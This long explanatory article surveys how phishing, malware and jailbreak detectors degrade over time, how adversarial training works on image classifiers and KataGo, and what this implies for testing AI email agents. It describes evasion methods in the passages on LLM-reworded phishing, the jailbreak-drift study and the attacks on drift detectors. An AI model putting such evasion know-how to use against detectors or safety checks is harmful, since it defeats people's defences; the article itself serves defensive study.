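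Part of the explanation is that language models also change legitimate mail. When people wrote the messages, phishing used persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or friendliness, more heavily than legitimate mail did, but most of that difference disappeared when language models wrote them. The models made phishing more persuasive, but for most combinations of techniques they made legitimate mail more persuasive by a larger amount. A detector that had learned to treat a warm, persuasive tone as suspicious would lose a useful clue even if phishers changed nothing.

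Detectors could be retrained on reworded emails, but it is uncertain whether that would help against emails reworded by a different model. Chen and colleagues tested the detectors as released, without retraining them, but one of their results is discouraging. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a detector based on T5, an older language model, that recognised 98.96% of machine-written phishing in its developers' test. What appears to be the same detector scored close to zero overall in the *SoK* comparison. It scored 0.41 on emails from GPT-5.4 and −0.15, worse than chance, on emails from Ministral.

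A detector by Nahmias and colleagues is more encouraging. They trained it only on older phishing and legitimate mail, but used language models to identify the social-engineering cues in each message, so it did not depend on exact wording. It achieved an F1 score of 91% on 333 targeted phishing emails written by a language model. (F1 combines the share of phishing caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) The test was small, and a clever attacker could presumably remove some of those cues too. Still, the result suggests that the features a detector learns to look for can matter more than whether its training set includes the latest wording.

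### An adversarial loop for email detection

Another approach is to have a language model invent new phishing during training. Xue, Spero and colleagues (2025), in *MultiPhishGuard*, built a detector from three copies of GPT-4o, one of which examines an email's text, one its links and one its headers. Each estimates the probability that the email is phishing. The system combines the estimates in a weighted sum:

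phishing score = (text weight × text estimate) + (link weight × link estimate) + (header weight × header estimate)

The weights add up to 1 and vary by email. During training, another copy of GPT-4o rewrites phishing emails to get them past the detector by replacing words, restructuring sentences or changing details such as the subject line. It also makes legitimate emails look slightly suspicious. The detector's mistakes guide the next round of rewriting, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make the combined verdict more accurate.

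The loop changes the weights but not GPT-4o itself. Suppose a reworded phishing email gets estimates of 0.3 for its text, 0.9 for its link and 0.8 for its headers. Equal weights give a score of 0.67. If training has shifted the weights to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0.75. The system detects this email better because it relies less on the part the attacker changed. The new weights would help much less against an attacker who also found a reputable-looking link and sender.

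MultiPhishGuard classified 97.89% of test emails correctly, compared with 95.17% for a version without the adversarial training. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 180 to 82 among 3,000 legitimate emails. Missed phishing emails fell from 12 to 2 out of 979. Removing the copy that examined links lowered accuracy more than removing the adversarial training did, to 90.95%.

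The high accuracy was measured on emails from public archives, not on fresh attacks. Of the phishing emails, 577 were from 2007 and 402 from 2024, while the legitimate emails came from collections dating from 2008 or earlier. This mixture could make the task easier, because modern-looking headers or links would indicate phishing in the test but not in a real inbox. Xue and colleagues do not describe keeping separate emails for training and testing. They also do not report how the finished detector performed against new rewrites, rewrites by another model or mail sent after its training. The loop improved results on archived mail, but it is unclear whether the gain would last against an attacker who adapts to the finished system.

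### Training people on known lures

Companies also train their staff on examples of phishing. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Over eight months in 2023, each employee received one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from ten lures. The organisation randomly assigned employees to a control group or to one of four kinds of training. Employees who clicked the link saw a page about recognising phishing if they were in a training group, or just an error message if they were in the control group.

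Averaged over the lures, trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjusting for the lure and other factors, Ho and colleagues estimate that a trained employee was 9.5% less likely to click. The mandatory annual security course had no clear effect. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

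The choice of lure mattered far more. The least effective lure, about an Outlook password, fooled 1.8% of employees, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Training also seemed to help more with some lures than others.

| Lure | Control group who clicked | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0%–1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7%–7.0% |
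| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4%–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9%–32.0% |

A company without a control group could easily mistake the effect of a different lure for the effect of training. If it sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June, the failure rate would fall from about 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything. A developer could make the same mistake with an AI agent by testing a new version on weaker attacks than those used on the old version. Testing only once is also misleading, since about 10% of employees clicked in the first month but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth.

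Other trials have had mixed results. An earlier study of about 14,000 employees, by Lain and colleagues, found that those who received this kind of training did worse than those who did not. *Does Phishing Training Work?* summarises a more favourable randomised trial with about 4,000 employees of a US financial technology firm, in which interactive training raised phishing reporting by 37% compared with a control group. Reporting phishing is different from not clicking on it, but it is still valuable because earlier reports would help defenders find phishing sites sooner.

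These trials are weak evidence of how much a model can learn from similar examples, because most employees barely looked at the training. At UC San Diego Health, more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later than those who left one unfinished, though they may already have been more careful. Employees also received training only after they had clicked. A developer can train a model on many thousands of examples, including ones it already handles correctly, without worrying that it will ignore them.

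In other ways, a company's staff are better protected than a model. Employees differ from one another, so even the vacation email failed with about 69% of them, and any who recognised it could warn the rest. Copies of the same model tend to respond alike, so a message that deceives one will probably deceive many others. An attacker can also test hundreds of drafts on a private copy of the model without alerting anyone, which would be very difficult to do with employees.

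## How security classifiers age and how the ageing is measured

Spam filters and phishing detectors get worse as attackers change their methods, but few studies have followed one unchanged detector month by month. Researchers who study malware (software written to do harm) have done this with large collections of dated programs. They found that detectors age quickly and that a very common kind of test hides this decline.

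### Changes in the inputs and changes in their meaning

Let x stand for everything a classifier measures about a message or program, and y for the correct label. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, split the probability of seeing the two together into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each kind of input turns up, and P(y | x) is how likely an input of that kind is to be malicious. Researchers call a change in P(x) alone virtual drift, and a change in P(y | x) concept drift in the strict sense.

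Suppose a phishing detector checks whether an email links to a file-sharing service. In January, 100 of every 1,000 emails do, and 10 of those are phishing. If 300 of every 1,000 emails contain such a link in June and 30 of those are phishing, only the inputs have changed, because an email with the link is still 10% likely to be phishing. If 100 still contain the link but 60 of those are phishing, the relation between the link and phishing has changed, and a detector that learned to treat these links as mostly harmless is now wrong.

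The choice of features a classifier measures can affect whether the relation between x and y changes. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) give the example of a new malware family that matches legitimate apps on every measured feature. The programs differ, but the detector receives the same x with a different correct y. They add that it is extremely difficult in practice to work out how much each kind of change contributes to a detector's errors, so security researchers usually call all these changes concept drift. Published decay figures therefore tend to combine their effects.

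### Ordinary and adversarial drift

Much drift would happen without any attackers, because app developers adopt new libraries and drop old ones, and people write emails about new products in new slang. According to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018), adversarial drift changes only the malicious samples, depends on which classifier the defender has deployed, and is meant to defeat that classifier. Two companies with different detectors could therefore provoke different changes in the same malware.

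*Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, cites the finding that malware writers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanners such as VirusTotal, then modify the code until no scanner detects it.

A fall in accuracy alone is not enough to identify adversarial drift. If a detector's catch rate drops from 90% to 70%, malware writers may have removed a feature the detector relied on, or a new advertising library may have spread through all apps, including malicious ones. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, calls even the connection between a model's errors and real drift "rather vague", since it depends on the model and the set-up. Developers need to know the cause because retraining on recent data may restore accuracy for some time after an ordinary change, but attackers will study the retrained detector too.

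Looking at which features changed gives better evidence. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, did this for Drebin, an Android malware detector that adds up feature weights much as a naive Bayes spam filter adds up word scores. They multiplied each feature's weight by the monthly change in the share of malware containing it. Links to Google's home page had a weight of −0.44 because they were typical of legitimate apps, but the share of malware containing them was rising by about 4.9 percentage points a month. This lowered the average malware score by 0.021 each month. An old encryption method used to hide malware code had a weight of +0.49, but it was becoming rarer, which also lowered the score.

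About 100 of the 465,608 features accounted for most of the decay. Over the two test years, the average score of legitimate apps barely changed, but the average malware score fell so far that after ten months Drebin classified typical malware as legitimate. This is consistent with malware writers adding innocent features and removing incriminating ones.

This does not prove that attackers were adapting to the detector. Heavily weighted features tend to rank highest because the measure includes the weight, and links to Google may have spread for reasons unrelated to evasion. Angioni and colleagues say more study is needed to establish that these features cause the decay. The evidence would be stronger if the features Drebin relied on had changed faster than equally common features it ignored, or if new malware evaded a deployed detector more often than an equally good unreleased one.

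### How random splits leak the future

Researchers often test a detector by cross-validation. They shuffle all their samples, divide them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. This works well if the data do not change over time. Malware does change, and shuffling lets the detector train on samples that are newer than some of those it is tested on.

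Suppose a new malware family appears in June 2016 and the collection contains 50 apps from it. Shuffling puts about 45 of them in the training set, so the detector only has to recognise about five apps that closely resemble ones it was trained on. A detector trained at the end of 2014 and used in June 2016 would have been trained on none of the 50.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) sets three rules for a realistic test. Every training sample must be older than every test sample. The malicious and legitimate samples in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can succeed by telling old apps from new ones, perhaps by checking for functions that Android added later. (The archived emails used to test MultiPhishGuard had a similar weakness.) Finally, the share of malware in the test must be close to its share in real use, which the paper estimates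 at about 10% for Android apps.

The last rule matters because detectors are usually scored by F1, which depends on the share of alarms that are correct. For example, a detector might catch 80% of malware and wrongly flag 5% of legitimate apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malware, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, for an F1 of 0.71. If 900 are malware, it raises 720 correct alarms and 5 false ones, for an F1 of 0.89. F1 rises because there are fewer legitimate apps to flag by mistake, even though the detector is no better.

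Following the rules requires reliably dated samples that cover a long period, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes. Pendlebury and colleagues used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, of which 12,735 were malware. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it, and as legitimate if none did. They trained the detectors on the 2014 apps and tested them, without retraining, on apps from each month of 2015 and 2016.

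Drebin's F1 fell from 0.91 under cross-validation to 0.58 in the time-ordered test. The F1 of MaMaDroid, which analyses how an app's functions call one another, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. MaMaDroid would have ranked first of the three detectors in the study on published scores, but it ranked last in the time-ordered test. Its developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99, in a test where 86% of the apps were malware.

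### Area under time

A detector tested over 24 months has 24 scores. To compare detectors, Pendlebury and colleagues reduce them to one number, the area under time (AUT). They average each pair of adjacent monthly scores, then average the results. If f(k) is the score in month k and there are N months:

AUT = [ (f(1) + f(2))/2 + (f(2) + f(3))/2 + … + (f(N−1) + f(N))/2 ] / (N − 1)

A detector that scored 1 in every month would have an AUT of 1. Suppose a hypothetical detector's F1 over four months is 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. The averages of adjacent months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the mean of those averages gives an AUT of 0.70.

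A detector that scored 0.70 every month would also have an AUT of 0.70. A company that retrains every two months would still prefer the declining detector, which averages 0.85 over that time. A company that rarely retrains would prefer the steady one, because the declining detector has dropped to 0.50 by the fourth month and is still falling. The AUT is therefore most useful alongside the monthly curve, or when calculated separately for shorter periods.

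In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, training on those from 2014 and testing on those from the next four years. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features as Drebin.

| Test year | AUT, Drebin | AUT, DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

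Over all four years the AUTs were 0.50 and 0.49, compared with F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84 under cross-validation. Ageing does not explain the whole gap. Drebin had an AUT of only 0.75 in its first three months, before it had much time to age, and cross-validation had the advantage of training on apps from all five years.

The decline was uneven too. Drebin's AUT fell to 0.31 in early 2017, recovered to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018, and then dropped to 0.14 in the last quarter. Someone who tested it only in that third quarter would have concluded it was ageing quite well. The original study had found the neural network more robust than Drebin over two years, but over four years the advantage disappeared.

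Other kinds of malware changed more slowly. A Windows detector trained on three months of data had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. Part of its decline came from the test collection, whose creators had deliberately included more elusive malware in 2018. A detector of malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97, though over only ten weeks.

### What it costs to slow the decay

Kan and colleagues compared several remedies on the Android apps. The most thorough was to label every new app each month and retrain on all of them. Active learning reduced the labelling by covering only the apps the detector was least certain about. A third remedy had the detector set doubtful apps aside for a person to check instead of classifying them.

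| Remedy | Apps to label or check over four years | AUT, Drebin | AUT, DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Label the least certain 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Label the least certain 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Label the least certain 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Label everything | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Refuse to decide | 29,391 (Drebin), 35,127 (DeepDrebin) | 0.54 | 0.61 |

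Labelling 1% of the apps achieved almost half the improvement of labelling all of them. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. At that rate, labelling 1% would take about half a day each month and labelling everything would take about 52 working days, so full labelling is more of an upper limit than a practical plan. Even with every app labelled, the detectors did slightly worse than under cross-validation, because some malware each month was unlike anything from earlier months.

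These results probably overstate how well retraining works. Pendlebury and colleagues note that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, and both studies assumed that the labels were correct. A company retraining every month would have to use the verdicts available at the time, some of which would later change.

To refuse to decide on unfamiliar samples, a detector needs a way to recognise them. In Barbero and colleagues' method, the detector first labels an app, for example as malware. The method then measures how unusual the app is compared with known malware, and calculates the share of known malware that is at least as unusual (0.03 if 3 in 100 samples are). If the share is below a chosen threshold, the method quarantines the app.

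In the original study, which used an earlier method, refusing to decide raised Drebin's AUT over two years from 0.58 to 0.72 but lowered MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.28. Somebody also has to examine the quarantined apps for as long as the detector is in use. The equivalent for an email agent would be asking the user about every doubtful message, which would soon defeat the purpose of having an agent.

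Both active learning and refusal depend on the detector being uncertain when it is wrong. An attacker who imitates legitimate samples closely enough will get a confident wrong answer, so nobody will label or quarantine the sample. Attackers can also target drift detectors. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attacks on a drift detector and a classifier working together. Sethi and Kantardzic describe an extreme case in which attacks overlap completely with legitimate data. Retraining on the same features is then useless, and the defender has to find new evidence. The contractor's message asking an email agent for an access key may be such a case, if its text is exactly what a real contractor would write.

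Angioni and colleagues tried to slow the decay without new labels by limiting the weight that Drebin could give to the 100 unstable features. Ordinary Drebin caught 76% of malware at first, while the version with the tightest limits caught less than 70%, so a comparison at release would have favoured ordinary Drebin. But ordinary Drebin caught only 29% by the sixteenth month, whereas the limited version mostly stayed between 50% and 60% before dropping to 36% near the end.

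### A longer and more recent record

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested ageing over a much longer period, using just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 (except 2015). They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had an F1 score of 97% on the held-back months, but averaged 59% on apps from 2016 and 2017 and 47% on apps from 2018 to 2025.

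Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and legitimate apps but could not find enough malware in some years, so changes in the class ratio may have affected the F1 scores. The share of malware that the detector missed does not depend on this ratio, and it also worsened, rising from 1.7% to 51% and then 64%, while false alarms fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. The detector aged by missing more malware, which its users would be slower to notice than a large increase in false alarms.

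How fast classifiers aged also depended on the collection. On an older set of Android apps, LightGBM trained on apps from 2012 missed 22% of malware from 2013 and 45% from 2015 to 2018. It started out much worse than on the newer collection but then declined less.

### Ageing in defences for language models

The nearest equivalent for language models is a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

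Weekly retraining largely fixed this without any human labelling of new data. The detector labelled each week's prompts itself, and Piet and colleagues retrained it on those labels. This cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms held at 0.1%. It worked because popular jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector could usually recognise a new version and learn from it. Piet and colleagues say that the method fails against completely novel attacks. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it, so the study measures how jailbreaks drift without such attempts. A determined attacker could make the detector age much faster.

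The detector was also a separate classifier that only labelled prompts, whereas an agent can miss a deception and still not comply. Decay rates from malware or phishing can't be applied directly to agents. Android detectors lost much of their accuracy within two years and SpamAssassin's rules lost effectiveness even faster, while the PDF detector's performance hardly changed in ten weeks. An agent might age more slowly than any of these, because a language model can use the meaning of a message and broad knowledge of how people cheat one another. It might also age faster, because an attacker can reword an email far more easily than rewrite a program without breaking it.

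The malware record justifies treating an agent's test score as valid only for a limited time, but only tests of an unchanged agent on later attacks can show how quickly the score goes out of date.

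## Image classifiers and Go programs trained against their attackers

Malware studies measure how a detector copes with whatever attackers send. Researchers working on image classifiers instead searched for the most damaging input an attacker could send and trained the classifiers on it. Their work gave adversarial training its standard formula. Most rival defences failed, which taught security researchers to distrust any defence that hasn't been tested against new attacks. Later experiments tested this kind of training on Go programs, which, like agents, take a series of actions while an opponent responds.

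### Small changes that fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. With images, the alteration can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave much like weighted sums.

Suppose a classifier takes the 3,072 values in a small colour image, each between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, and adds up the results. An attacker adds 0.03 to each value with a positive weight and subtracts 0.03 from each value with a negative weight. Every change raises the total, which increases by 0.03 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.6. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.08. Spammers who added good words to a message exploited the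 same weakness in a simpler classifier.

In a neural network, the attacker finds the right direction from the gradient, which shows how the loss (a measure of the model's error) responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method changes every pixel of an image x by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

attacked image = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

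This attack takes only one step to compute, so a developer can repeat it throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, giving equal weight to ordinary and attacked images, and kept recomputing the attacks as the network changed. Its error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% for one type of noise and 90.4% for another. But the test used the same one-step method as the training, so it didn't show how the network would do against a better search.

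### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change to the image. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and L is the loss. Inside the brackets, the attacker picks the change in S that gives the highest loss. E averages that loss over all images, and the developer looks for the weights that make the average as small as possible.

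For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Nobody can feasibly compute the exact worst change for a large network, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step attack in smaller steps. Their training loop works like this:

1. Take a batch of images and make a random permitted change to each.
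2. Change each pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the current model's loss, and trim any total change larger than 8. Do this seven times.
3. Adjust the model's weights to lower its loss on the attacked images.
4. Take the next batch and attack the adjusted model from scratch.

Danskin's theorem justifies adjusting the weights this way. For smooth functions, a small adjustment that lowers the loss at the worst input also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but in practice the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

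The method works only if the attack used in training comes close to the worst case. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches found many different changes to each image, but all did about the same damage. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would rarely find anything much worse, although a few isolated exceptions could exist.

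The CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The training lowered accuracy on unaltered images, since an ordinary network of the same design got 95.2% of them right. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, the trained network was still 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack.

Network size mattered too. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, which made them as useless as an email agent that rejects every message.

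### Why one-step and precomputed attacks fell short

When the permitted changes were large, the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks had no resistance to PGD. They had overfitted to the narrow range of changes that the one-step method produces. Training on one-step attacks can also distort a network's gradients so that a single step misleads the attacker, a problem called gradient masking. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, describes a sign of it: some networks trained this way resisted attacks computed from their own gradients better than attacks made without access to those gradients. Knowing the network should help an attacker, so the training had disrupted the search for attacks without removing the networks' weaknesses.

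Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that the attacks used in training do not always have to be strong. They trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and attacked each one using PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, starting from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
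| One step of 8, starting from a random change | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10, starting from a random change | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16, starting from a random change | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

A step of 8 from the original image changes each pixel value by either 8 or nothing, so the network never trains on the changes in between. A random start adds those changes to training. A step of 16 undoes this benefit because it pushes the changes back to the limit of 8. Wong and colleagues conclude that training attacks can be weak as long as they span the whole set of permitted changes, but that test attacks should be strong.

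The two networks that scored zero under PGD were among the most accurate on unaltered images, so a developer who checked only accuracy on such images could have chosen one of them. Wong and colleagues call the failure catastrophic overfitting, because accuracy under PGD drops to zero suddenly during training.

Training on attacks prepared in advance also did poorly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined a method that adds attacks computed on one network to the training data for a second. When attacks could change each pixel by up to about 4 out of 255, the second network was 16% accurate, compared with more than 70% for a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of precomputed attacks, because the second network's training also used one-step attacks. But precomputed attacks have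 a drawback, because they target the first network's weaknesses and training creates a network with different ones.

### How other image defences fared

Researchers proposed many alternatives to adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, excluding those with mathematical proofs. All nine were meant to withstand attackers who knew everything about the model.

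Seven of the defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues used techniques like this to break six of the seven completely and one partially.

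The other two defences, Mądry and colleagues' method and the one with precomputed attacks, were both forms of adversarial training. Neither did worse than its developers had claimed, although the second's developers had claimed much less. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

After this, developers tested their defences more carefully, and by 2020 nearly all of them used adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences and got around all of them, reducing most to the accuracy of an undefended baseline model. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for all defences, but it shows that running an adaptive attack proves little by itself. Many developers had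 reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, so an automated test suite could not have replaced someone studying each defence.

Adding another defence to adversarial training could make it worse. One defence re-encoded pixel values so that attackers could not use gradients directly, and its developers reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues attacked the combination and reduced its accuracy to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network had not been trained against strong attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several later defences that were combined with adversarial training.

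Adversarial training held up partly because it does not depend on hiding anything from the attacker. The network had already been trained on attacks that used its exact weights, so evaluators who ran PGD were repeating the kind of attack used in training. Its developers also claimed only about 46% accuracy against changes of a stated size, and later attackers working within that limit could lower it only slightly further.

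### Attacks outside the permitted set

The formula does not protect against changes outside S. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) calls this overfitting to the type of change used in training. A network trained to resist small changes to every pixel may fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few pixels or rotates the image slightly.

A developer can include several types of change in S, but Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that resistance to one type can rule out resistance to another. Their proof uses a simple task in which the correct answer is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the answer. Many weak features are mostly noise, but each is slightly correlated with the answer.

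Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each leaning towards the correct answer by 0.02 on average. Their sum is then about 200 on the correct side, with random variation of about 100, so it gives the right answer about 98% of the time. An attack that changes every feature by up to 0.04 can move the sum by 400 and reverse it, but can't flip the strong feature. An attack that changes one feature by up to 2 can flip the strong feature, but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier therefore needs to rely on the strong feature against the first attack and on the weak ones against the second. Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier for this task has an error rate of at least 50% when averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

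The conflict was milder on real images. Networks trained on several types of change usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained on one. The worst case was handwritten digits, where a network trained on three types was only 52% accurate, partly because it had learned to mask its gradients. Attackers could cause still more errors by combining types, such as a slight rotation with small pixel changes. The equivalent for an email agent would be a message that mixes two attack families the agent had seen only separately.

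### Robust overfitting

Even within S, longer adversarial training could make a network less robust. Ordinary networks, by contrast, usually keep improving on new images as training continues, or at least do not get much worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that a network's error rate on new CIFAR-10 images under PGD attack fell to 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the error rate rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Over the same period, the networks kept getting better at resisting attacks on their training images.

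Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. The training loop computed new attacks throughout, but always on the same images. A developer who keeps generating new attacks for the same few hundred simulated inboxes might have a similar problem.

No standard remedy for overfitting worked better on its own than stopping training early, at the point when accuracy under attack was highest on images kept out of training. With early stopping, Mądry and colleagues' method had 43.2% error, about the same as the 43.4% of a newer method that had seemed to be a substantial advance.

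### The Go program that lost to a weak player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

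In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained an attacker by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could also query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. After training, the attacker won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits, although the attacker loses to human amateurs.

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not recognise the danger until it is too late. Amateurs can learn this "cyclic" attack, and beginners can easily learn to defend against it.

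In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because the program is already superhuman, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and the weakness is easy to describe. Playing Go well also requires withstanding an opponent, so making the program more robust should not have to make it play worse.

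### Training on known positions

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence in December 2022, by starting some of KataGo's practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The share of these games was 0.08% at first and later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games without using search, and the December 2023 version did not lose to it.

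Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the December version. An updated cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536 visits.

*Beyond the Board* (2024) describes another attacker, which won 91% of games at 512 visits with a new trick called the "gift attack". KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and gains nothing in return. It then tries to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this, and the attacker brings a seemingly dead group back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a marker for moves the rule forbids.

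KataGo's developer added positions from both new attackers to its training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Adversarial positions made up a tiny part of KataGo's training, so a larger share might have worked better. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against that attacker stopped improving. They then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.

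KataGo learned each defence quickly, winning more than 95% of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits. It also kept beating attackers from earlier rounds, whereas Dalvi and colleagues' retrained spam filter became vulnerable to old tricks again. The likely reason is that KataGo's training data still included games from every earlier round.

But the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker outside the nine rounds, starting from an early version of the original attacker. Training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

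The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which analyses the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The resulting program played at a professional level, but an updated cyclic attacker beat it too.

| Program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
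| KataGo, December 2023 | Updated cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Updated cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Newer cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | From the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Updated cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

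### What KataGo had learned

Most of the successful attackers used some version of the cyclic trick. The versions differed in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences are minor to a human, and the same defence works against all of them. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general rule, and developers worry that agents will take the same shortcut.

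The defences helped, but only when KataGo searched deeply. At 4,096 visits, the new attacker won 4% of games, far below the original attacker's 97%. Another new attacker also failed against the nine-round KataGo when KataGo searched deeply. At 256 visits, however, the new attacker learned to beat the nine-round KataGo faster than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended version.

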